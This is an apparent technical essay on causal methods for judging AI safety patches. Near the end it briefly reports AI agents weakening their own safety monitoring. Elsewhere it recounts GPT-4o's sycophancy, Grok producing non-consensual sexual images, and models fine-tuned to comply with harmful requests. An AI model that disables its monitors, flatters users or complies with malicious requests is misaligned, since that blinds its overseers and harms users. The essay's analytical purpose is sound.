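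The flip interventions in *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (McClean, Levis and colleagues, 2025) start from the choice the developer would have made anyway. A flip towards patching changes nothing if the developer would have patched, and otherwise switches the patch on with a probability that depends on the recorded history. The analyst can set this probability to zero wherever the developer's choice was certain or nearly certain. The effect then describes only situations in which the developer might or might not have patched, such as days when the alarm was moderately high.

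Effects over several days are harder to interpret, because a flip on Monday changes the alarm on Tuesday and so which choices can be flipped. Because a flip depends on what the developer would otherwise have chosen, the analysis also requires a stronger form of sequential exchangeability, which rules out unrecorded causes shared by successive patch decisions. This assumption would fail if a manager's unrecorded instructions led the team to patch more in some months, even if those instructions had no direct effect on violations.

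### When results influence how much data each option gets

Adaptive choices can bias even a simple average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, studied experimenters who give more trials to options that have done well so far. They proved that, under two natural conditions, the average result for each option tends to be too low. An option with unlucky early results gets few further trials, so its average stays too low, whereas an option with lucky early results gets many more trials, which dilute the luck.

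Their smallest example, restated for filters, has a developer try filter A for one day and filter B for the next. On the third day the developer uses whichever had the better result, or A if they tied. If each filter gives a good day half the time, the expected share of good days in the log is 43.75% for each. Both filters look worse than they are, although in this symmetrical case the difference between them is still right on average.

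The bias shrinks with more data, but confidence intervals can remain wrong. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally good treatments and $T$ periods. For the first half, a coin toss decides each period's treatment. In the second half, the treatment with the better average so far has a 90% chance of being used in each period. If a single outcome has a standard deviation of 1, each treatment's final average is biased downward by about $0.27/\sqrt{T}$, a little under a fifth of its standard error.

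Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias, but the resulting estimates don't follow a normal curve. In the second half, each outcome has a weight of 10 if its treatment looked worse at half-time and about 1.1 if it looked better, so the noise from that half is three times as large for a treatment that looked worse. Over many repetitions, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either way need not contain the truth 95% of the time.

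Martingale limit theorems show when the normal curve returns. Given everything recorded before day $t$, the error in that day's weighted outcome averages zero:

$$E\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_t=a\}\,Y_t}{\pi_t(a \mid h_t)} - Y_t^{a} \;\middle|\; h_t\right] = 0$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{A_t=a\}$ is 1 if the developer chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. Such errors resemble a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets, where earlier results may decide the size of the next bet but cannot make it favourable. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. In a long series, the average error is approximately normal if no single day dominates and the total variance approaches a predictable value. In the example from Hadad and colleagues, the total variance remains unpredictable because it depends on which treatment happened to be ahead halfway through.

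The variance should stabilise under many patching rules. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) shows that it does so if the treatment probabilities depend only on recent history and do not become too small. A rule that patches with probability 0.75 after a high alarm and 0.25 otherwise meets both conditions, and its variance stabilises because high and low alarms average out over many days. A rule that gives most of the remaining year to whichever patch did best in January fails the first condition, because its probabilities continue to depend on January's results.

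For rules of that second sort, Hadad and colleagues give less weight to periods in which a treatment was unlikely, which stabilises the variance but adds a small bias that disappears in long experiments. No weighting can help if the developer abandons an option after a few tries.

### Adaptive choices when violations are drifting

Hadad and colleagues assume that the potential outcomes in every period come from the same distribution. Li and Zhao don't assume this, and they warn that methods that do can be biased when conditions change. For example, suppose a patch does nothing. For 100 days violations average 60 per 100,000 conversations, and the developer uses the patch with probability 0.1. For the next 100 days violations average 40 for unrelated reasons, and the developer, now confident in the patch, uses it with probability 0.9.

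Patched days will average $(10 \times 60 + 90 \times 40)/100 = 42$ violations and unpatched days 58, so the useless patch seems to prevent 16. If the developer weights each day by its own treatment probability, both averages become 50:

$$\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{10 \times 60}{0.1} + \frac{90 \times 40}{0.9}\right) = \frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{90 \times 60}{0.9} + \frac{10 \times 40}{0.1}\right) = 50$$

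Zhang and van der Laan (2025), in *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs*, propose using the average treatment probability over the whole experiment instead. This makes estimates more precise and needs less overlap. Each option must have some chance of being used at some point in the experiment, but not necessarily at every point, so a developer could follow a strict threshold in some months and randomise in others. But the method assumes that the outcome depends on treatment and recorded covariates in the same way throughout. In the drifting example the average probability is 0.5, and weighting by it gives 42 and 58 again. For a product whose users and attackers keep changing, day-specific weights seem safer, though they make the estimate noisier.

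Li and Zhao's method is also limited because it assumes that each period's outcome depends only on that period's treatment, which rules out carryover.

### Stopping at a good result

Developers also use results to decide when to stop testing. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) argue that the emphasis on negative bias misleads practitioners, because that bias applies to an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. They show that stopping when results look good, or picking out the option that looks best, biases the average upward. If a filter gives a good day half the time and the developer tests it until the first good day, the expected share of good days in the test is 69%.

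A developer who keeps patching until the violation count falls can report a large drop even if none of the patches work. In the Poisson example, a week with at least 60 violations triggered the first patch, and such weeks averaged 63. Suppose the developer then tries a new patch every week until the count is 40 or lower. If all the patches are useless, this takes about 12 weeks on average, and the final week has about 37.5 violations on average. The developer could report a fall of 40%, although the underlying rate was 50 throughout. Measuring for a few more weeks without changing the patch would reveal the mistake.

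Checking repeatedly for statistical significance causes the same problem. If a developer tests a useless patch at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, there is about a 19% chance that at least one test will be significant. Confidence sequences prevent this. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the truth. The developer can check the results every day and stop at any time. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) develops confidence sequences for a single subject, and *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) develops them for average effects under arbitrary adaptive designs. The single-subject version is guaranteed only as the number of time points grows, so it may be unreliable early in a trial. A confidence sequence is also wider at any one time than an ordinary confidence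 interval.

Reporting only the best of several patches needs a separate correction. If ten useless patches have equally precise and independent estimates, the best will appear to reduce violations by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The same bias arises when a developer picks the best alarm threshold from old logs and then measures its performance on those logs. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) avoids this bias by repeatedly learning a rule from the data up to some point and evaluating it only on later data, and proves that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples. For effects on a fixed set of prompts, an easier remedy is to run the chosen patch on new prompts.

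### Why known probabilities are not enough in a single series

A developer who randomises its patch decisions knows the treatment probabilities exactly. In a study of many independent people, this knowledge can make up for a bad model of the outcome, because doubly robust methods give the right answer in large samples if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. With a single series, whether this protection holds depends on which effect the developer wants to estimate.

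Van der Laan and Malenica consider the marginal effect at a given time, such as the difference in the probability of a bad day on day 30 between filtering every day and never filtering. No doubly robust method exists for this effect in one series. With many users whose filters were randomised separately, an analyst could find and weight those who happened to receive one of these sequences. One series has only one 30-day history, and the chance that coin tosses would leave the filter on every day is about one in a billion. The analyst must instead work out how often good and bad days would follow one another under constant filtering, which relies on the outcome model.

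In the filter example, suppose the developer tosses a fair coin every day but fits a model in which today's risk depends only on today's filter, leaving out the tendency of bad days to follow bad days. The estimated effect on day 30 is −0.30, when the true effect is almost exactly −0.50. This error occurs even though the developer knows every treatment probability, and a longer series would not correct it.

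Van der Laan and Malenica propose a different target, for which known probabilities do help. At each time they take the context, a summary of the recent record, and define the effect of treatment in that context. They then average over the contexts that actually occurred:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(E[Y_t \mid C_t, A_t=1] - E[Y_t \mid C_t, A_t=0]\Big)$$

where $C_t$ is the context on day $t$ and $N$ is the number of days. In the filter example, the context is whether yesterday was bad, and the average effect is −0.30. The coin tosses ensure that filtered and unfiltered days have similar contexts on average, so a doubly robust method recovers −0.30 even with the faulty model. A martingale limit theorem supplies the confidence interval.

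This target excludes the benefit that builds up when the filter stays on, but the same approach works for blocks of several days. The effect of filtering throughout a block, measured on its last day, is −0.42 for two days and −0.49 for four, which is nearly the whole long-run effect. Longer blocks leave less data to compare. If a coin toss sets the filter each day, only one four-day block in 16 has it on throughout, and one in 16 has it off throughout. A 400-day trial contains 100 separate four-day blocks, so the developer would have about six of each to compare.

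## Can a series of different fine-tunes count as one repeated treatment?

The filter in the last few examples works the same way every time the developer switches it on, so each filtered day adds evidence about one treatment. Fine-tunes rarely repeat like this. A developer who retrains a model in January to refuse requests for malware, and again in March to respond better to people in distress, has applied two different treatments once each. If an analyst records both as $A=1$, the g-formula will pool the days after each fine-tune as if both were the same treatment.

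### Switchable patches and weight patches

The single-unit g-formula relies on four conditions that switchable patches meet much better than weight patches do:

| Condition | Switchable patch | Weight patch |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment is the same each time | The same rule or threshold comes back | Training data, starting model and random seed usually differ |
| The untreated state can return | Within seconds | Only if the developer restores an earlier version, which also removes any later patches |
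| Carryover is limited | The model keeps nothing, but users may keep new habits | Later versions inherit the change, and users may keep new habits |
| Conditional stationarity | Plausible while the rest of the system stays the same | Each new patch changes how the model responds to the same conditions |

Epidemiologists say that a treatment has several versions when one label covers different interventions. Pooling them does no harm if they all have the same effect. Otherwise the estimate depends partly on how long each version was in use. Suppose one fine-tune prevents 30 violations per 100,000 conversations and stays in place for 90 days, and its replacement prevents none and stays for 10. The average over all 100 days is 27 violations prevented per 100,000 conversations, but it would be 15 if each fine-tune had stayed for 50 days.

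A patch that can be switched on and off can also have versions. The effect of a line in the system prompt depends on the model, so the same line may have had different effects on the August and October versions of GPT-5. A trial of such a patch is safest if it starts and ends between two updates to the weights.

Removing a single weight patch is difficult when others came after it. If a developer adds three fine-tunes in turn, restoring the model from before the first removes all three. To remove only the first, the developer would have to repeat the other two on the original weights, which would produce a model nobody has ever used. Some patches are easier to remove. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that a provider can add to models its customers have already fine-tuned. A provider that stores the adapter separately can take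 it out again, much like a switchable patch.

### Carryover and irreversible treatments

The single-unit g-formula can handle an effect that lasts for months if the effect passes through recorded variables, such as yesterday's violations or the alarm. Direct carryover, which bypasses those variables, is harder to handle. A user's habit of rephrasing blocked requests may be an example, because the alarm might not register it.

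Piccininni and colleagues point out that if treatments from up to three periods ago still affect the outcome directly, the schedule must include four treated periods in a row and four untreated periods in a row. The analyst needs the first run to predict the outcome under constant treatment, because the current treatment and the previous three must all be "on", and the second to predict the outcome under constant control, where all four must be "off". Without such runs, the analyst has to rely on a statistical model to predict these outcomes.

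Runs long enough to outlast carryover use up time quickly. Suppose the direct effects of a patch last for four weeks after the week of treatment, and the developer alternates five weeks on with five weeks off. A year contains five runs of each kind, and only the last week of each run is free of carryover from the previous one. If weekly violation rates have a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000, the estimated difference between on and off weeks has a standard error of about 6, compared with about 3 if there were no carryover and every week counted. Two runs of 26 weeks would also give a standard error of about 3, but the patch would then change only once, and anything else that changed at the same time would look like its effect.

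If every past treatment can directly affect the present, no run is long enough, because each day's treatment history occurs only once. Comparing treated with untreated periods can then test only whether treatment has any effect, as with the acne gel. Piccininni and colleagues show that this test is valid if outcomes do not affect one another and no outside cause changes over time, but a longer trial may not make it more powerful.

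If a patch's effect is permanent, a longer trial that switches the patch on and off can be less likely to detect it. Suppose a patch permanently lowers violations by 10 per 100,000 from its first use, and the developer alternates 14 days off with 14 days on, starting with it off. If daily rates have a standard deviation of 10, the expected difference between off and on days after the first 28 days is 10, or about 2.6 standard errors. After a year, only 14 of the 182 off days came before the first use, so the difference has shrunk to 0.8, or about 0.7 standard errors.

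This patch resembles the vaccine in Piccininni and colleagues' example, which gives lifelong immunity and so hides the effect of the next vaccination. Similarly, if one fine-tune removes nearly all violations of some kind in a live service, the next has almost none left to prevent. But a developer, unlike a doctor, can apply the second fine-tune to a copy of the original model and measure its fixed-prompt effect there.

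### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how far a developer can return to an earlier state. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then restored the earlier weights:

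| Date in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version | Original |
| April 24 to 25 | Update reaching users | Original |
| April 26 to late April 27 | Updated version | Original |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | Updated version | Changed |
| The 24 hours or so after the rollback began on April 28 | Mixture of both versions | Not stated |
| Afterwards | Earlier version | Not stated |

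Psychologists who study single subjects call this a withdrawal design, in which the researcher introduces a treatment, removes it and checks whether the behaviour changes both times. Here the treatment was the update, and the new prompt and the rollback were patches. The problem was clear to OpenAI within two days of the full release, and the company describes the restored version as more balanced. This is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but OpenAI published no violation rates for those days, so the size of the effect is unknown.

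A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two patches. All users had the updated weights with the changed prompt for less than a day, from late on Sunday until the rollback began on Monday. The old weights then gradually replaced the new ones over about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the changed prompt afterwards. If it did, the service never returned to its original state during this period, and the final days show the combined effect of both patches. If it removed the prompt during the rollback, the two changes overlapped in time. OpenAI could still separate the effects for a fixed set of conversations by running both sets of weights with both prompts.

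The days after the rollback are an imperfect substitute for days on which the update had never happened, because restoring the weights did not undo the update's effects on users and their conversations. People who continued an old conversation still had the sycophantic answers in it, and those answers became part of the restored model's prompt. OpenAI also found that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly. Some people may have made decisions based on the model's encouragement, or started checking its answers for flattery.

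OpenAI had compared the versions before the release in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users, normally at random, and compares them with the rest. Random assignment removes confounding, but the test missed the problem because it measured the wrong outcome. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and people often like an agreeable answer. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the new version because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

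The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One added a training reward based on users' ratings, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, adding up the effects of the individual changes would have given a wrong estimate of the update's overall effect.

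### How much fine-tunes vary

Even the same training recipe does not always produce the same model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instructions with no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control the random parts of training, and scored 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed.

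Part of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, which gives each score a standard deviation of up to about 2 points. Fraser and colleagues still found some variation after removing this randomness, so the seed mattered too. The training data mattered more. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, it became much less harmful than when they trained it on the answers in the original datasets.

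Two studies also repeated safety training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B. Across 35 matched comparisons at different stages of training, the seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in needless refusals on one test. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of the same set-up, with harm scores of 24 and 32 before a simulated attack and 20 in both runs after it. These two runs are weak evidence about retraining, because the test had only ten prompts and the model's answers also varied at random.

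Variation between seeds matters when a developer trains a new model with the same recipe and expects the same result, but not when the developer restores an exact copy of a model.

A patch's effect can depend even more on the model that receives it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe. Their patch retrains a model on a single example, a harmful question followed by a refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 95.5% of malicious requests, and the patch reduced this to zero. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, somewhat below its level before the harmful training. Zhang and colleagues write that the method works regardless of how many harmful examples the model was trained on.

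Li and colleagues tested this patch on two models, each with six sets of training data, and found much less consistent results. On Llama 3.1 8B trained on 100 harmful examples, the patch raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 100%. On the same model trained on 1,000 examples from a different harmful dataset, the share rose only from 11% to 13%. Gains across all twelve settings ranged from 0 to 82 percentage points, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 25.

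Li and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and they used different test questions and a different grader from Zhang and colleagues. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between the papers, but the rival method's gains also varied widely within Li and colleagues' own tests. Their adapter's gains were more consistent, ranging from 78 to 99 points in the same settings. A weight patch can therefore have a fairly stable effect, but a developer would need to check this for each kind of patch.

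### Describing patches by shared features

A search of preprints from January 2025 onwards found no g-formula analysis of a model's patch history. The closest result, *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026), gives a general g-formula method for unstructured data such as text and images. There are several ways to adapt the g-formula to a series of different fine-tunes, but evidence about them has to come from other settings.

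One approach is to replace the label "patched" with features that all the patches share, such as the number of safety examples in the training data. The analyst then models the effect of patch $j$ as

$$\delta_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{j1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{jp} + u_j$$

where the $x$ terms are the features and $u_j$ is the part of the effect that they do not explain. The features are useful if $u_j$ is usually small.

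An experiment by Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggests that this can work under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. A separate model scored its answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The table compares a random choice of safety examples with a selection made up entirely of refusals, spread evenly over different kinds of harm:

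| Safety examples | Random choice | Refusals across kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The number of examples predicts the score well when the selection method stays the same. For random selection, a straight line between the results for 100 and 250 examples predicts a score of 1.54 for 150, close to the observed 1.48. The same line is off by 0.35 for the refusals, so the analyst needs to record the type of example too. Even that may not be enough, because with 100 examples, the average scores for the seven selection methods in the study ranged from 1.39 to 1.91.

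A developer's real patches would be harder to describe. Pham and colleagues started every fine-tune from the same model and changed only the safety examples, whereas successive patches start from different models and change many things at once. If a developer describes 12 patches with four features, the regression has five coefficients to estimate, which leaves seven degrees of freedom to estimate the variation not explained by the features. Confounding by indication can also return. A developer that collects more safety examples for problems that are harder to fix may find that its largest training sets seem to work worst.

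### Averaging over patches

A simpler approach is to accept that the patches differ and estimate their average effect. Here the sample size is the number of patches. If their true effects vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and each estimate has its own standard error $s$, the average over $J$ independent patches has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{J}}$$

Logging more conversations can reduce $s$ but not $\tau$. Suppose a developer measures each patch by the percentage of violations it removes, and the true effects have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 8 percentage points. With 12 patches, the standard error is at least $8/\sqrt{12} \approx 2.3$ points, even with unlimited conversations. Halving that minimum would take 48 patches. Few models receive that many major changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about its first year.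 With five patches, the standard error would be at least 3.6 points.

The developer also learns little about any single patch from the average. If the 12 patches removed 20% of violations on average, the 95% confidence interval for that average would be about 15% to 25%. A 95% prediction interval for the next patch would be about 2% to 38%, assuming that it resembles the others and that effects are normally distributed.

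These figures assume that the estimates are independent and unbiased. Patches that build on one another are unlikely to have independent effects, so 12 such patches may provide less information than the formula implies. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that the estimates share. If the developer makes every patch after an unusually bad week and estimates its effect by comparing behaviour before and after, regression to the mean will exaggerate all 12 estimates and their average.

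### Letting effects drift

Another approach is to let a treatment's effect change over time. Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal estimands and identification of time-varying effects in non-stationary time series*, combine the g-formula with a state-space model, in which the coefficients of a regression can move from day to day. With one recorded covariate $L$, such as an alarm reading taken after the day's violations, their equation for the outcome is

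$$Y_t = m_t + b_t A_t + c_t A_{t-1} + r_t Y_{t-1} + k_t L_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise and the other lower-case letters are the changing coefficients. A similar equation describes the covariate:

$$E[L_t] = n_t + p_t A_t + q_t Y_t + w_t L_{t-1}$$

where the expectation is given the variables on the right. An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the estimated coefficients as each observation arrives. Today's treatment has an immediate effect of $b_t$, and the effect of yesterday's treatment on today's outcome is

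$$c_t + r_t b_{t-1} + k_t\left(p_{t-1} + q_{t-1} b_{t-1}\right)$$

The first term is direct carryover, the second passes through yesterday's outcome and the third passes through the covariate.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to several years of smartphone data from people with bipolar disorder to learn how calling or texting close contacts affected their mood. The effects differed between people and changed over time. *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data* (Cui, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) later found that allowing for unrecorded causes can shrink the texting effect earlier work reported for one participant.

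The model relaxes conditional stationarity, but Cai and colleagues still assume that outcomes depend on a limited part of the past and that effects are stable within periods. They also provide a plot for checking which treatment sequences the data can support, because a flexible model cannot make up for treatment patterns that rarely or never occurred.

A patch that stays on for months creates this difficulty. Suppose the violation rate without the patch and the patch's effect each change by a random amount every day, independently and with a standard deviation of 1 per 100,000. While the patch is on, the developer observes only their sum. After 100 days, the uncertainty about the patch's current effect has a standard deviation of about 7 per 100,000, even if the developer measures each day's rate perfectly. If the patch has no carryover, switching it off for one day a week would keep this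 standard deviation to about 2 per 100,000.

Such breaks are practical for a filter, but for a weight patch the developer would have to restore the earlier version every week or keep some users on it longer through a staggered rollout. A new fine-tune may also change the effect abruptly, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour within days. When daily figures are noisy, a statistical model built for small changes will spread such a jump over many days and misestimate the effect before and after it. The analyst can avoid this by giving each fine-tune its own coefficient, but each fine-tune then counts as a separate treatment that the developer has used only once.

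## Where does the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fail for a deployed model?

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails when something missing from the log affects both the developer's decision to patch and the violations that follow. A filter's effect is then hard to evaluate, even if the filter works the same way every time. The unrecorded jailbreak in the second two-day example did not cause this problem, because engineers responded only to the recorded alarm.

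### Reasons for patching that the log leaves out

Several kinds of cause can do this:

| Unrecorded cause | How it affects patching | How it affects violations |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack that the alarm misses | Engineers hear about it from users or online, and patch | More users try it |
| Press coverage or legal pressure | Managers want a quick response | Readers copy the misuse, or avoid it |
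| Staff judgement | An engineer patches because the model's answers seem wrong | Whatever the engineer noticed also raises the risk |
| Other changes in the same release | The team ships them together with the patch | They raise or lower violations themselves |

X, Elon Musk's social network, faced fast-spreading misuse and public pressure at the same time. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with the AI chatbot Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how users soon found that Grok would undress people without their consent. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and reported investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9, according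 to The Independent, and added technical limits later.

A forensics firm cited by Firstpost found that use of the feature had already peaked on January 2. If we compared the days around the peak with the days after January 9, we would therefore attribute to the restriction a decline that may have begun without it. Public pressure gave X a reason to act and may also have changed how many people tried the feature, although these reports do not establish how large either effect was.

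Unrecorded judgement is a familiar problem in medicine. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) discusses HIV patients, whose doctors long used the count of CD4 immune cells to decide when to start treatment. Two patients with similar counts may still get different treatment because their doctors differ in training and experience, or because one patient is more inclined to seek care. These differences are hard to measure and can also predict how the disease progresses. AI developers rely on judgement too. If OpenAI had acted on its testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the reason would not have appeared in its metrics.

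Other changes made at the same time as a patch also make its effect hard to isolate. Around the time of its October 2025 update, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. If such changes always arrive with the patch, positivity fails and the data show only the combined effect of the patch and the other changes, even if the log records them all.

### Errors in the measurement itself

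A change in the grader can produce a false improvement without any confounding. Suppose the true violation rate stays at 0.10% and the grader still catches 90% of violations, but an update cuts its false alarms from 0.10% to 0.05% of harmless answers. The measured rate falls from about 0.19% to 0.14%, an apparent improvement of about a quarter. False alarms are hard to avoid when violations are rare. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some of them to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

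A developer that has kept the conversations can correct this error by grading both periods again with the same grader. Regrading cannot remove the effect of a hidden attack, because the extra violations really happened.

Scores can also improve because the developer trained the model on the test, or on the standards the grader applies. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, and uses them to teach the model and to track its performance. This is sensible if the guides are right, but a model might learn to satisfy them in ways that do little for people in distress. Ratings by OpenAI's clinicians are only a partial check, because the same group also wrote ideal answers, though not every clinician necessarily did both.

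A weakened monitor would also make violations seem rarer. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened some of its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A hidden attack that makes a good patch look harmful

Suppose a switchable patch prevents 5 violations per 10,000 conversations. On 30% of days an attack is circulating that the log does not record, and it adds 20 violations per 10,000. Engineers hear about the attack from colleagues, so they use the patch with probability 0.8 when it is circulating and 0.2 when it is not. With 10 violations per 10,000 on an ordinary unpatched day, 1,000 days would look like this:

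| Attack (not in the log) | Patch | Days | Mean violations per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 240 | 25 |
| Present | Off | 60 | 30 |
| Absent | On | 140 | 5 |
| Absent | Off | 560 | 10 |

The developer sees only that violations averaged 17.6 per 10,000 on the 380 patched days and 11.9 on the 620 unpatched days, so the patch appears to add 5.7 per 10,000. The g-formula and inverse-probability weighting would also give 5.7, because the log contains nothing for them to adjust for. More days of data would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

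VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, give a simple formula for the error. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the share of patched days and the share of unpatched days on which the hidden cause is present, and let $\gamma$ be the number of violations it adds. The bias is $\delta\gamma$. Here the attack was present on 63.2% of patched days and 9.7% of unpatched ones, so

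$$\underbrace{-5}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{0.535}_{\delta} \times \underbrace{20}_{\gamma} \approx 5.7$$

The formula is this simple only if the hidden cause is binary and its presence adds the same number of violations with and without the patch. If the analysis also adjusts for recorded variables, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ must be the same at every level of those variables.

### Sensitivity analysis

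The developer cannot learn $\delta$ or $\gamma$ from this log, but can calculate what the patch's effect would be for a range of plausible values. This is a sensitivity analysis. Starting from the apparent effect of +5.7, the corrected effects are:

| Difference in how often the cause is present ($\delta$) | Adds 10 violations | Adds 20 violations | Adds 30 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +4.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
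| 0.3 | +2.7 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |

The conclusion that the patch does harm therefore holds only if no hidden cause has a $\delta\gamma$ above 5.7. The developer can use earlier attacks it recorded to help judge whether such values are realistic. For any fixed $\delta$ and $\gamma$, the standard error stays the same, so the developer can also subtract $\delta\gamma$ from both ends of the confidence interval.

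VanderWeele and Arah apply the method to a study of coronary artery disease. In that study, 67% of patients had relief from symptoms after bypass surgery, compared with 36% after treatment without surgery. The adjusted difference was 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 45). A hidden cause that raised the chance of relief by about 52 points would erase the difference if it were 60 points more common among surgery patients. If it were 30 points more common, the difference would shrink to 15.5 points (1.4 to 29.6). VanderWeele and Arah think a hidden cause strong enough to erase the benefit is unlikely because the study had already adjusted for 74 variables, an argument few developers could make about a patch log.

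The timing of a hidden cause can matter as much as its strength. *Applying two approaches to detect unmeasured confounding due to time-varying variables* examines a design that compares each person's risk of heart inflammation in a period after COVID-19 vaccination with the same person's risk in a control period. It tests whether a hidden cause could explain an apparent tripling of risk. A cause that was more common in the control period could not, even at the greatest strength considered. One that was more common in the period after vaccination could, but only if it multiplied the risk in that period by more than seven. For a patch, the first cause would correspond to an attack that was fading before the patch arrived, and the second to an attack that was still spreading afterwards.

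The E-value summarises sensitivity in one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the estimated effect. For an estimated risk ratio $R$ above 1,

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

and for a ratio below 1, the analyst first replaces $R$ with $1/R$.

*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (Sium, 2026) extends the E-value to repeated treatments. If hidden causes contribute equally at each of $T$ decisions and their biases multiply, the analyst replaces the estimated risk ratio $R$ in the E-value formula with $R^{1/T}$. In a simulation with two decisions and an estimated risk ratio of 1.73, a hidden cause acting at only one decision needed associations of 2.85 to explain away the effect, while one acting at both needed only 1.96. In Sium's reanalysis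 of a published study of insulin resistance and heart disease, the E-value fell from 2.09 to 1.63.

This matters for developers that make many patch decisions. If patching seems to halve violations, $R = 2$ and the E-value for a single decision is 3.4. If the confounding is spread evenly over ten decisions, the E-value at each is 1.35. A slight tendency to patch for unrecorded reasons could therefore explain a large apparent effect, provided it biased the estimate in the same direction every time.

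An E-value doesn't show whether a hidden cause exists or in which direction it biases the estimate. In Sium's simulation the true risk ratio was 1.87, so the hidden causes had made the effect look smaller than it was.

Other methods limit how widespread the confounding can be. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022), which covers treatments that change over time, includes a sensitivity model in which unmeasured confounding affects only a fraction of the population. For a single deployed model, the equivalent would be to limit the share of days when staff patched for reasons missing from the log. A developer may find this share easier to estimate than a risk ratio.

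### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is something that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected hidden cause can. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, vaccinated people were less likely to be hospitalised for flu (risk ratio 0.82) and also for injuries (0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.91). A flu vaccine does not prevent injuries, so the researchers concluded that the adjustment had missed some difference between the groups, probably in how carefully people looked after their health.

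A developer that filters requests for malware could track violations in medical advice as a control, as long as the filter never acts on those conversations. This works less well for a weight patch, because retraining a model on one topic can change its answers on others. A safer control is a second product that attackers also target but that never receives the patch.

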